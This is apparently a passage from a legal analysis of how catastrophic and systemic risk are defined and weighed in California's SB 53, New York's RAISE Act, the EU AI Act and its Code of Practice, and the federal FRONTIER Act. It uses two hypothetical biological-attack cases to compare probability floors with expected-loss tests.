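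*Bigbee* can guide the interpretation of SB 53 but does not control it. In tort, foreseeability helps judges decide whether a defendant owed the victim a duty, and the Supreme Court of California called it "a primary consideration" for that purpose in *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975). SB 53 creates its duties by statute, so a court would need only the ordinary meaning of "foreseeable." Courts in New York and Illinois need not follow *Bigbee* either. Illinois judges consider the likelihood of injury separately from its foreseeability when they decide whether a duty of care exists, which is a reason to think that "foreseeable" sets no minimum probability there.

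"Foreseeable" therefore mainly excludes kinds of harm that nobody had reason to expect. The word "material" mostly determines whether a known danger can be too improbable to count.

### Two meanings of "material"

"Material" can be read as setting a minimum probability. On this reading, a risk is material if it has more than a trivial chance of coming true, and a developer may ignore anything less likely. The legislature gave no figure, so a court would have to decide what counts as trivial, and it could defend a threshold of 1 in 100 or 1 in a million.

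"Material" can also describe how much a risk matters, taking its probability and its size together. The best-known model for this importance reading is securities law, where companies may not mislead investors about material facts. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), according to FindLaw's copy of the opinion, Basic Incorporated publicly denied that it was in merger talks, then announced a merger in December 1978. Shareholders who had sold their shares after the denials sued.

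The Court had to decide when merger talks that may come to nothing are material. Some lower courts had treated such talks as immaterial until the companies agreed on price and structure. That rule resembled a floor, since it let companies ignore a possible merger until it was fairly likely. The Court rejected it and adopted a test from an earlier appeals court decision, in a passage that Open Textbooks for Hong Kong reprints. Under that test, materiality depends on balancing "the indicated probability that the event will occur" against the event's anticipated magnitude, in light of the company's activity as a whole.

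For example, if a merger would raise a share's value by $20 and has a 10 per cent chance of happening, the prospect is worth about $2 a share, and a seller would want to know about it. A 1 per cent chance of a $200 gain is worth the same. Neither the Court nor the appeals court set a minimum probability.

The test still requires a minimum degree of importance, which the Court did not specify. NYU Law's *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* asks whether probability multiplied by magnitude must reach $1 million, $10 million or some other amount. It also warns that jurors who know an event happened may overestimate how likely it had seemed beforehand. That problem would be severe in a trial after a mass-casualty attack.

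Medical law is a closer match, because doctors must tell patients about material *risks*, whereas companies must tell investors about material *facts*. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a federal appeals court heard the case of a surgeon who had not mentioned a roughly 1 per cent chance of paralysis. It held that whether a risk is material depends on both how likely the injury is and how serious it would be, so even a very small chance of death or serious disability may require disclosure. California's Supreme Court adopted a similar duty in *Cobbs v. Grant* later that year. But a 1 per cent chance is 100,000 times the chance in Case B, and doctors do not list every complication that could conceivably kill a patient.

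### Which meaning fits the statute

The grammar of the definition favours the floor reading. The definition refers to a material risk "that" something will happen, which ordinarily means the chance of it happening. It also specifies separately how bad the event has to be, which suggests that "material" refers only to probability. Supporters of the importance reading can reply that "more than 50" deaths includes everything from 51 deaths to human extinction. How much a chance of such an event matters depends on how many people would probably die.

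Courts try to interpret a statute so that none of its words is redundant. A developer could argue that the importance reading makes "material" redundant, since any risk of killing more than 50 people is important. This argument fails for extremely small chances, because almost nobody would consider a 1 in a trillion chance of 51 deaths important. The redundancy argument is stronger against the floor reading. Under *Bigbee*, a risk is foreseeable only if it is likely enough for a prudent person to consider, so "foreseeable" already excludes the trivial probabilities that "material" would exclude under the floor reading.

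That argument deserves only modest weight, because the drafters were not careful about repetition. The July text required developers to explain how they excluded models that "do not pose material catastrophic risks", although its definition of catastrophic risk already required the risk to be material. The final act omits this clause.

Courts also presume that a word has the same meaning throughout a statute, and SB 53 uses "materially" again in the same sentence. A model materially contributes to deaths if its part in causing them is more than trivial. By analogy, a material risk would be more than trivially likely, which supports the floor reading but implies a low floor. Other provisions use the word to mean important. A developer must publish any "material modification" to its framework and must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk. In both, the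 change or falsehood is naturally read as material if it would matter to someone relying on the document. The act also refers to "materially increased catastrophic risk", which fits either reading, since a risk can grow in probability or in severity.

A change to the whistleblower provisions gives clearer evidence of what the legislature meant by "material". The July text protected employees who reported that a developer's activities "pose a catastrophic risk". The enacted text protects them only if the activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. The added words would have changed little if every catastrophic risk were already a substantial danger. The legislature therefore seems to have regarded "material" as a lower standard than "substantial", so if "material" sets a minimum likelihood, that minimum is probably low.

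The floor reading also produces an odd result once harm has occurred. Developers must report harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". Suppose an attack kills 200 people, and everyone agrees that its chance beforehand was 1 in 10 million. With a floor of 1 in 1 million, no catastrophic risk existed, so the developer could argue that this clause did not require a report. Legislators probably did not intend a disaster's improbability to excuse a company from reporting it.

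Two further provisions favour the importance reading in California. Courts must construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes, which weakens the usual argument that a law imposing penalties should be read narrowly. The legislature also found that care should be proportional to the scale of the risks, which makes it hard to justify a reading that treats a billion deaths the same as 60. However, this finding only describes the care that legislators hoped developers would take and creates no duty.

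The New York State Senate's amending bill, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, includes almost the same finding. The Illinois Senate's version of SB 315 had no findings before its definitions, although a separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly contained the proportionality language. An Illinois court working from the SB 315 text would have less reason to consider scale and might give more weight to grammar.

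On balance, the importance reading fits California's act better, but the grammatical argument for the floor reading is strong enough that a developer could adopt that reading in good faith. A court that preferred the importance reading would probably not multiply figures mechanically. Securities law defines materiality by what a reasonable investor would consider important, and a reasonable person can give little weight to a number that nobody can support.

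### What the fixed threshold does to Cases A and B

Under the floor reading, the minimum probability is the same for every incident that passes the severity threshold, so a developer may ignore a risk of a billion deaths if it may ignore an equally likely risk of 51. Under the importance reading, the minimum probability falls as the number of deaths rises.

The table shows the lowest yearly probability that would count as material on each reading. The floor is one in a million. For the importance reading, the cut-off is 0.06 expected deaths a year, assuming that a court accepts Case A as material but nothing less important.

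| Deaths in the incident | Floor reading | Importance reading |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or fewer | Never counts | Never counts |
| 60 (Case A) | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 6,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 600,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 billion (Case B) | 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 17 billion |

The floor reading covers Case A but not Case B. The importance reading covers Case B, and would do so even if the chance were a thousand times smaller. A court that applied the arithmetic strictly would come close to adopting the fanatical reading, because a developer would have to treat odds of one in many billions as material whenever someone could describe a large enough disaster.

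The importance reading could also leave out Case A. If a life is worth $10 million, the expected loss in Case A is $600,000 a year, so a cut-off of $1 million would exclude it while including Case B, where the expected loss is $1 billion. That would be strange under a law that sets its severity threshold at just over 50 casualties, which suggests a court should choose a much lower cut-off. But a lower cut-off would also reduce the minimum probability at which the largest disasters count as material risks.

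Neither reading covers harms below the severity threshold. A model with a 50% chance each year of causing an incident that kills 40 people has an expected toll of 20 deaths a year, more than 300 times that of Case A. Yet the model presents no catastrophic risk under either reading if nobody else is seriously injured and the property damage is small.

Anyone applying a floor also has to decide which years and scenarios to add together. The definition specifies no period, but it covers the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, which suggests counting risk over the model's whole life. Over ten years, the chance in Case B adds up to about 1 in a million, which is the floor. A developer might also divide biological risk into twenty scenarios, each with a yearly chance of 1 in 10 million, and dismiss each one for falling below the floor. If the scenarios do not overlap, their combined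 yearly chance is 1 in 500,000, which is above it. Since the definition covers an incident involving "any" of the three kinds of conduct, it is better to add up the scenarios for each model before comparing the total with a floor.

### Capabilities that "could pose" the risk

A large developer's frontier AI framework must describe how the company defines and assesses thresholds for deciding whether a model has "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". In practice these are capability thresholds, levels of measured ability that the developer treats as a sign of serious risk. When "catastrophic risk" is replaced by its definition, the developer must look for capabilities that *could* pose a *foreseeable and material* risk that its work *will* materially contribute to mass harm. "Could" applies to the capability, "foreseeable and material" to the risk, and "will" to the harm.

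The framework must first cover how the developer assesses capabilities, and then how it applies mitigations "based on the results" of those assessments. Because assessment comes first, it concerns what the model could do before the developer's safeguards reduce the danger, so a strong filter does not show that the underlying capability is harmless.

In Case B, suppose the safeguards stop 999 of every 1,000 attacks that would otherwise succeed. Without them, the yearly chance of catastrophe would be about 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10 million, well above a floor of one in a million. Even a developer that adopts the floor reading should therefore recognise that the capability could pose a catastrophic risk, and explain in its framework how it identifies and controls that capability. The same developer could consistently conclude that the model it released, with safeguards working, presents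 no catastrophic risk. It needs both estimates and should label them clearly, because a reader who mistakes one for the other will be wrong by a factor of 1,000.

Other provisions also cover the possibility of a catastrophic risk, by requiring the framework to address mitigations for "the potential for catastrophic risks" and the use of outside parties to assess that potential. This wording widens what a developer has to consider without changing the definition of a catastrophic risk. The practical effect is limited, because California requires the developer only to describe how it "approaches" each subject and lets it choose its own thresholds. New York requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, which gives a regulator more reason to object to a framework that mentions biological weapons without specifying what test result would cause concern.

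### Why a broad reading costs less under a disclosure law

If a court wrongly counts a risk under a ban on release, the public loses the model, which in Case B could mean losing benefits worth more than a billion dollars a year. The same mistake under SB 53 would require an assessment and some extra pages in a published report. Suppose the assessment costs $500,000. In Case B, where the expected loss is $1 billion a year, it would be worth doing if it had just a 1 in 2,000 chance of leading the developer to eliminate the risk. In Case A, it would need a 5 in 6 chance to pay for itself within a year.

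Wrongly leaving a risk out can do more harm than wrongly including one, because the state and the public may never learn that the developer knew of it, and no outside expert can check the estimate. Under a disclosure law, then, a judge who is unsure whether a small probability is material has good reason to decide that it is. Under New York's repealed ban, the same decision would have had much heavier consequences. Applying the definition broadly could also have heavier consequences if Congress adopted it in the FRONTIER Act, which would let federal officials suspend a model.

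Including more risks still has drawbacks. A report that gives a hundred remote dangers equal space is less useful than one that concentrates on five serious ones. A developer must also comply with the framework it publishes, so a promise to manage a remote risk is enforceable. And any statement about catastrophic risk could lead to a penalty if it turns out to be materially false. In the online discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, participants debated whether this penalty gives companies another reason to avoid discussing catastrophic risk. One of them thought the penalty was beneficial as long as the act also makes companies give enough detail, and that it probably does.

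How a developer reads "material" can determine whether its statements are true. Suppose a company with Case B's forecast in its files announces that its model "presents no catastrophic risk". The statement is accurate if "material" sets a floor of one in a million, but false if it means important. The act exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances, which would protect a company that had studied the definition and recorded why it adopted the floor reading. A company that never considered the question would have a weaker defence. Publishing the estimate, the period it covers and the meaning given to "material" would be safer than a general denial.

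Even if "foreseeable and material risk" is read broadly, SB 53's disclosure rules let a developer comply by describing Case B honestly and following a weak framework, without doing anything more about the risk. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) prefers New York's original duty not to release models that pose unreasonable risks, because it would have provided recourse against companies that fail to protect the public.

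### Who can settle the phrase

In California, only the attorney general can sue for the act's civil penalties, but a court might also have to interpret "catastrophic risk" in an employee's retaliation suit. State agencies have little power to clarify the term. From January 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend annual updates to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but this duty does not cover "catastrophic risk". The Office of Emergency Services can adopt regulations recognising equivalent federal rules on incident reporting, but it cannot use that power to set a minimum probability.

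New York is better placed to issue guidance. Its new AI office, within the Department of Financial Services, has rulemaking authority, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The office could specify a period for risk estimates, or require developers to combine related scenarios or report any estimate above a set figure. From 2028, it must also publish yearly reports that include any recommended changes to the law. Its rules would not bind courts in California or Illinois, but most large developers operate in all three states and would probably prepare one set of estimates to satisfy the strictest state's rules.

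A developer facing a penalty would have difficulty arguing that the phrase is too vague to enforce. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups made a similar complaint in 2025 about the whistleblower standard of "specific and substantial danger", calling its terms "inherently subjective". But courts tolerate more uncertainty in civil rules for businesses than in criminal laws, and they have long enforced open-ended standards such as reasonable care. The exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith also makes it less likely that a company will be penalised for misjudging what is "material". The developer's argument would be stronger if the state penalised it for omitting a risk like Case B without ever having indicated how small a probability it expected companies to report.

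## Applying "systemic risk" in the EU AI Act

Unlike SB 53, the EU AI Act has a general definition of "risk". *Article 3* defines it as a "combination" of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. A provider, the Act's term for a company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market, therefore can't judge a risk by likelihood or severity alone. But the Act has no formula for combining the two. Multiplying them to get the expected loss fits the definition, but so does using a grid of likelihood and severity bands, which can rank Cases A and B differently.

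### How the Act selects models

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under Article 3(65), a risk is systemic if it meets three conditions:

- it is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models;
- it has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of negative effects, "actual or reasonably foreseeable", on society as a whole or on matters such as public health, security and fundamental rights;
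- it can spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the businesses that build on a model.

The likelihood element in the definition of "systemic risk" is the phrase "reasonably foreseeable", which applies only to the negative effects. A risk that is systemic because of the models' reach does not have to involve foreseeable harm.

The Act does not use even that phrase when it classifies models. A model has high-impact capabilities if they match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, and Article 51 presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them. The Commission can also designate other models, using criteria such as autonomy, the size of the training data and the number of business users. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model can pose systemic risk because it is very capable or because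 it has a significant impact on the internal market for other reasons.

Nobody has to estimate the chance of a catastrophe at this stage. The developers in Cases A and B used more than 10^26 operations, so the presumption covers both models, and it would still cover them if the chance of an attack were one in a trillion. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) objects that computing power is a poor proxy for danger, because a smaller model could pose a systemic risk if someone built it into critical infrastructure, while a larger one might pose none.

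A provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk because of its "specific characteristics". A company that trained a model only on pure mathematics might be able to argue this. A forecast that few people will attempt an attack is a weaker basis, because it is about the world outside the model.

### What "possible" adds

Once the Act covers a model, its provider has to consider how probable systemic risks are. The EU AI Act's *Article 55* (2024) requires providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", including the sources of those risks.

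Every risk involves chance, so a "possible" risk is one that may not exist at all. Suppose that, after testing, a provider still sees a 5 per cent chance that its model can design a dangerous pathogen. The provider doesn't know whether the model presents a biological risk, but the risk is possible, so the provider has to investigate it. The word "possible" matters less in Cases A and B, where the model can certainly give expert-level help. The small number in those cases is the chance of an attack, which falls under "probability" in the Act's definition of risk.

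Read literally, "possible" also applies to "mitigate", so a provider would have to reduce risks it has not confirmed. Article 56 limits this duty by requiring measures to be proportionate to the risks. Under Recital 114, providers should also assess and mitigate systemic risks continuously, so a single estimate at release is not enough.

Article 55 doesn't specify how much mitigation is enough. The test of whether the remaining risk is "acceptable" comes from a separate document, the Code of Practice.

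### The steps in the Code of Practice

The final version of the EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) appeared on 10 July 2025, after nine months of drafting led by independent experts appointed by the Commission. Signing it is voluntary. Providers may show compliance with the Act in other ways, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

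The procedure for catastrophic risks is in the Code's Safety and Security chapter, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute reprints as *Safety & Security Chapter*. A provider must complete the whole procedure before it puts a model on the market.

| Step | What the provider produces | Who picks the figures | Is a qualitative answer enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify risks (Measure 2.1) | A list that includes four risks the Code specifies | No figure needed | Yes |
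| Write and model scenarios (2.2, 3.3) | Pathways from the model to the harm | The provider, which decides how many scenarios to write and in how much detail | Yes |
| Estimate (3.4) | The probability and severity of harm for each risk | The provider | Yes |
| Set risk acceptance criteria (4.1) | Tiers of model capability, with a safety margin | The provider, which must justify its choice | Not for tiers, which must be measurable |
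| Decide whether to proceed (4.2) | A finding that each risk and the overall risk are acceptable | The provider | Yes, with a detailed justification |

### Identifying risks and writing scenarios

The four specified risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Every signatory has to analyse all four, however unlikely it thinks they are. The entry on biological weapons has no minimum number of deaths, so Cases A and B both go on the list.

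A provider that has not signed the Code could argue that an attack killing 60 people would have no "significant impact on the Union market", and the Act sets no casualty threshold that would rule this out. Signatories cannot make this argument because they have already agreed to treat the risk of such attacks as systemic.

For other risks, the provider starts with five broad types, such as risks to public health or to fundamental rights, and considers whether each risk fits the Act's definition. None of the characteristics that the Code calls essential concerns probability. The Code also names contributing characteristics, including harm that spreads faster than anyone can respond, harm that is difficult to reverse, and disproportionate harm caused by a few people. A provider in doubt about the list of risks should interpret it in light of the probability and severity of the harm. An extremely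 low probability could therefore help to keep a risk off the list, unless it is one of the four specified risks.

The provider then writes "appropriate" scenarios for each risk. At this step, it could leave Case B out of the analysis without anyone deciding that its probability was too low. Suppose the provider writes a detailed scenario in which a lone attacker poisons a crowded building, but none in which a contagious disease spreads around the world. Its later estimate of biological risk would cover events like Case A but not the billion deaths in Case B.

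The Code offers some protection against this. Signatories must use state-of-the-art methods to model each risk, and the Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A biological risk assessment that left out pandemics would be hard to defend on either ground. Even so, an auditor should read the list of scenarios before the estimates, because precise estimates are of little use if they cover the wrong scenarios.

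### Estimating probability and severity

Measure 3.4 requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. The estimates may be "quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative". The Code's examples include a single label such as "moderate" and a grid entry such as "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high". A provider could therefore report Case B as "very unlikely, critical impact" without giving the figure of 1 in 10 million.

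Labels like these hide large differences at the extremes. Suppose a provider's lowest likelihood band is anything below 1 in 100,000 a year, and its highest severity band is anything above 1,000 deaths. Case B and a 1 in 200,000 yearly chance of 2,000 deaths both fall in the cell where those bands meet. The second risk has an expected loss of 0.01 deaths a year. Case B's expected loss is 10,000 times larger, but the grid does not distinguish the two. A provider that treats everything in its lowest likelihood band as acceptable has also adopted, perhaps unknowingly, a de minimis floor of 1 in 100,000 a year.

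The Code makes it harder to split a risk into many scenarios and dismiss each as too unlikely. Signatories must estimate "the systemic risk", which includes all of its scenarios, and later also decide whether the overall risk from the model is acceptable. If each of the four specified risks had a separate 1 in 2 million yearly chance of causing mass deaths, each would be below a limit of 1 in a million, but their combined chance would be about 1 in 500,000 and exceed it.

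### Setting risk acceptance criteria

Risk acceptance criteria are tests that a provider sets in advance to decide whether a remaining risk is acceptable. For the four specified risks, the criteria must include measurable tiers that the provider defines by what the model can do. The model must not yet have reached at least one of these tiers. For example, one tier might be helping an untrained person make a known pathogen, and the next might be helping an expert design a new one. The provider must also describe the safeguards it would need at each tier.

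If the models in Case A and Case B give the same help, they would be in the same capability tier and need the same safeguards, though the expected loss is far larger in Case B. The Code allows providers to add risk estimates to their tiers but doesn't require it, so a provider can complete this step without choosing a maximum probability.

A provider that does add estimates can choose between very different tests. The table applies two of them to the cases. Under the first, a floor, any mass-casualty risk with a yearly chance below 1 in a million is acceptable. Under the second, a risk is acceptable if it causes an average of less than one death a year.

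| Test | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, no margin: below 1 in 1 million | Unacceptable | Acceptable |
| Floor, tenfold margin: below 1 in 10 million | Unacceptable | Unacceptable, but exactly at the limit |
| Floor, hundredfold margin: below 1 in 100 million | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Expected loss, no margin: below 1 death a year | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Expected loss, tenfold margin: below 0.1 deaths a year | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
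| Expected loss, hundredfold margin: below 0.01 deaths a year | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

With no margin, the two tests give opposite answers in both cases, and the Code expressly forbids neither. But the provider must justify how its criteria ensure that the risks are acceptable. This is difficult if the floor is the same for 60 deaths and a billion, because the Act defines risk by severity as well as probability. Defenders of the floor could reply that it takes severity into account if it applies only to mass-casualty events. This is a crude way to combine severity and probability, but the Act doesn't require a refined one. A provider could justify its criteria more easily if it lowered the floor as the possible death toll rose.

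The expected-loss test also has a weakness, because it allows a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of killing 60 people, which few regulators would want to defend in public after an attack. A provider could accept only risks that pass both tests, in which case neither model would be acceptable without better safeguards.

The safety margin must be "appropriate" and must allow for three kinds of uncertainty: changes in the model's abilities after testing, errors in the assessment, and safeguards that attackers get around. The Code sets no minimum margin. Suppose, as before, that the safeguards in Case B stop 999 of every 1,000 attacks. If someone publishes a bypass and the safeguards then stop only 990, the yearly chance rises from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million, and the risk no longer passes the floor. A provider that used the floor without a margin would therefore have released a model that a single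 new bypass could make unacceptable.

### Deciding whether to proceed

A signatory to the Code may develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, repeat the assessment and, where necessary, restrict, withhold or withdraw the model. This makes the Code more like the release ban in SB 1047 than the disclosure duties in SB 53. But SB 1047 would have left a court to decide what was "unreasonable", whereas under the Code the provider writes the test for "acceptable" and applies it to its own model. Measure 4.1 doesn't mention the model's benefits, so a provider can't simply assume that a useful product makes a larger risk acceptable.

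The provider must give its reasons to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, in a Model Report. The report has to contain:

- a detailed justification for accepting the risks, including the safety margins;
- the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
- the risk estimates, with a comparison between the risk with safeguards in place and the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities.

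For Case B, that comparison would be between 1 in 10 million with the safeguards and about 1 in 10,000 without them. A regulator who saw both figures would understand that the model's acceptability depended almost entirely on the safeguards. Providers that use labels might instead report "very unlikely" and "unlikely", and the regulator would have to ask how much the two likelihoods differed.

The AI Office normally receives the full report. Signatories publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information from it.

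### Whether EU law excludes hypothetical risks

A provider might argue that Case B is too speculative for the Act to cover, because EU law doesn't allow precautions against a purely hypothetical risk. The EU's Court of First Instance, now the General Court, set out this rule in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (T-13/99) on 11 September 2002.

The case, recounted in *The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002), concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster. Danish authorities feared that bacteria in livestock would become resistant to the drug and pass that resistance to people, making related medicines useless. Denmark didn't yet use those medicines to treat people, and its own report acknowledged that there was no acute threat. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and said a full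 assessment would need quantitative evidence of resistance passing from animals to humans. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, banned the drug anyway in December 1998, and Pfizer, the world's only producer, sued.

The court upheld the ban. It held that a preventive measure can't be based on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk", but that authorities need not wait for conclusive proof or for the harm to occur. They must first obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow. Politicians, not scientists, then decide what level of risk is unacceptable, and judges intervene only if there is a manifest error. According to the court's press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), risk entails "some probability" of harm, and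 authorities can't set the acceptable level at zero.

This gives the Act a minimum standard of evidence rather than a minimum probability. Suppose a survey yields a 1 in 10 chance that AI will cause a disaster by means nobody can describe, while another forecast puts the chance of a biological attack at 1 in 10 million, based on tests of the model, the measured failure rate of its safeguards and records of past attempts. The survey's figure is a million times higher but much closer to conjecture. The court in *Pfizer* could hardly have set a minimum probability, since it upheld the ban without a reliable figure for the risk.

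The ruling does allow a public authority to choose a probability above which it will act, and the authority may consider how severe, widespread and reversible the harm would be. It could therefore tolerate a 1 in a million chance of 60 deaths but not a 1 in 10 million chance of a billion deaths. The court gave weight to the fact that antibiotic resistance is virtually irreversible, as a billion deaths would be.

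Case B satisfies the rule only because its probabilities are known by assumption. A real forecast of a billion deaths would be easier to challenge. Testers can measure whether the model gives expert-level help and how often its safeguards fail, but no biological attack has killed nearly that many people, so the severity estimate would depend on simulations and expert judgement. A court might accept that the biological risk was real and still reject the largest casualty figure as conjecture. The rule therefore also limits the fanatical reading, because imagining a worse disaster isn't enough for an advocate to succeed, nor is a risk above zero enough for an authority to ban a model.

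*Pfizer* also limits what public authorities may do, whereas Article 55 imposes duties on companies, so the ruling would apply most directly if a provider challenged a Commission order to restrict a model. It gives a provider little excuse for not assessing a risk, because the court treated scientific assessment as the way to find out whether a risk is more than hypothetical. The word "possible" in Article 55 is consistent with this, since a provider has to investigate risks that may turn out not to exist. After assessing a risk, the provider could rely on *Pfizer* to argue that an expensive safeguard needs better evidence than a bare possibility.

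The Code's recitals adopt the more cautious part of the ruling but don't repeat the warning about hypothetical risks. Signatories recognise the importance of the precautionary principle where scientific data don't yet permit a complete assessment, and agree to consider where current trends in AI development are heading. Leonelli's *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* describes the principle as an inner limit on the EU institutions' broad discretion over risk. On that view, someone might challenge the Commission for ignoring a well-supported risk as well as for overreacting to a poorly supported one.

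### The complaint that providers set their own limits

Carey argues that the Act turns systemic risk into a "flexible yet uncertain legal category" and leaves the companies that create the risk to define it. He predicts that they will focus on risks they can measure technically. As evidence, he points out that the Code's drafters moved risks to fundamental rights from the main list to a list of optional considerations.

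Theodoros Karathanasis, a legal researcher at Grenoble, finds the Act's wording ambiguous. According to *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, Chair AI Regulation's summary of his paper, terms such as "high-impact" and "significant impact" overlap and support two interpretations of the definition of systemic risk. A provider could use that uncertainty to argue that a serious risk isn't systemic.

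The final Code addresses part of this criticism. Signatories can't argue that biological attacks, loss of control, cyberattacks or manipulation fall outside the definition, and they have to consider fundamental rights when they look for other risks. The complaint about delegation is much stronger for the acceptance criteria. As the tests above show, two companies could follow every step, assess identical models with identical forecasts, and still reach opposite decisions.

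The same gap exists in the Act's rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, whose providers must reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann notes that the Act has no numerical thresholds for harms such as bias or loss of privacy, and relies on regulators and standards bodies to develop them over time. He compares this approach to the safety engineering principle that operators should reduce a risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. A provider of a frontier model could use that principle to justify its criteria, but it would have to show what the next safeguard would cost.

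The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter defended it in a statement published with the final text, a month before Carey's article. They said they had faced "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", and judged the result the best framework of its kind in the world. They also asked the Commission to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years, and to let the AI Office issue guidance as the technology changes.

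They replied to the complaint that the definition is vague by saying that its core is clear: the risk must be specific to capabilities at or beyond those of the most advanced models. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to these duties, and warned that hundreds of models might soon pass the computing threshold. They wanted the Commission to raise the threshold or announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks at the frontier. This is a reasonable answer about which models the Act should cover, but it leaves to later guidance the objection that providers choose how much risk is acceptable.

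### Enforcement and guidance as of December 2026

The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to test it, require a provider to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, far above the penalties in the American state laws.

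Only the AI Office can enforce the rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Office will have the help of a panel of 60 independent experts, a lead scientific adviser and a confidential channel for whistleblowers. An employee who knew that a company had left a forecast like Case B out of its Model Report could use that channel.

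The Office may not have enough staff to question such forecasts. The safety chapter's drafters wanted the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the group Pour Demain that found the projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The article adds that the Commission's November 2025 proposal to delay the rules on high-risk systems doesn't directly affect the Office's powers over general-purpose models.

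Neither the Act, the Code nor the Commission's August notice sets a maximum acceptable probability. The Commission can change the computing threshold, but that would alter which models the duties cover, not how much risk their providers may accept. The AI Office is responsible for guidelines and codes of practice, and could use them to specify a period for risk estimates, require figures for the four specified risks or set a limit that becomes stricter as the possible death toll rises. Without such guidance, a provider in Case B should record the estimate, the evidence behind it, the acceptance test and the margin, so that the Office can dispute each separately.

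## Federal bills that weigh benefits against catastrophe

The FRONTIER Act would make a model's usefulness part of the legal test, whereas California, New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk without reference to it. Reps. Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced the bill in the US House as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. It copies the states' "foreseeable and material risk" and their severity threshold, and adds a standard called "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer meets that standard if its safeguards are adequate to ensure that the model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", taking into account the probability and magnitude of both.

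The bill copies the state laws with some changes. The state laws cover only expert-level help with a weapon, while the bill covers any help "that is not publicly available" and adds cyber weapons. Cases A and B fall within both versions, subject to what "material" means.

### Who has to meet the test

The test applies only to "very large" developers, which have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. A company that had spent $9 billion would be exempt, even if its model presented the same risk as Case B. "Large" developers, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending, must publish a frontier AI framework and hire an auditor to check each year whether they followed it. The auditor does not assess whether the model's benefits outweigh its risk.

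A very large developer must also hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the benefit-risk comparison as the benchmark for the IVO's work, which would proceed as follows:

1. To obtain a licence, the IVO submits a plan setting out its metrics and methods. The Under Secretary must find every element adequate to ensure that the models it assesses meet the standard.
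2. At least every six months, the IVO reports to the government and the developer on whether the safeguards are adequate, and recommends any corrections needed to meet the standard.
3. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do. The IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
4. The developer publishes a redacted copy of the report.
5. If the IVO decides that a model fails the test in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

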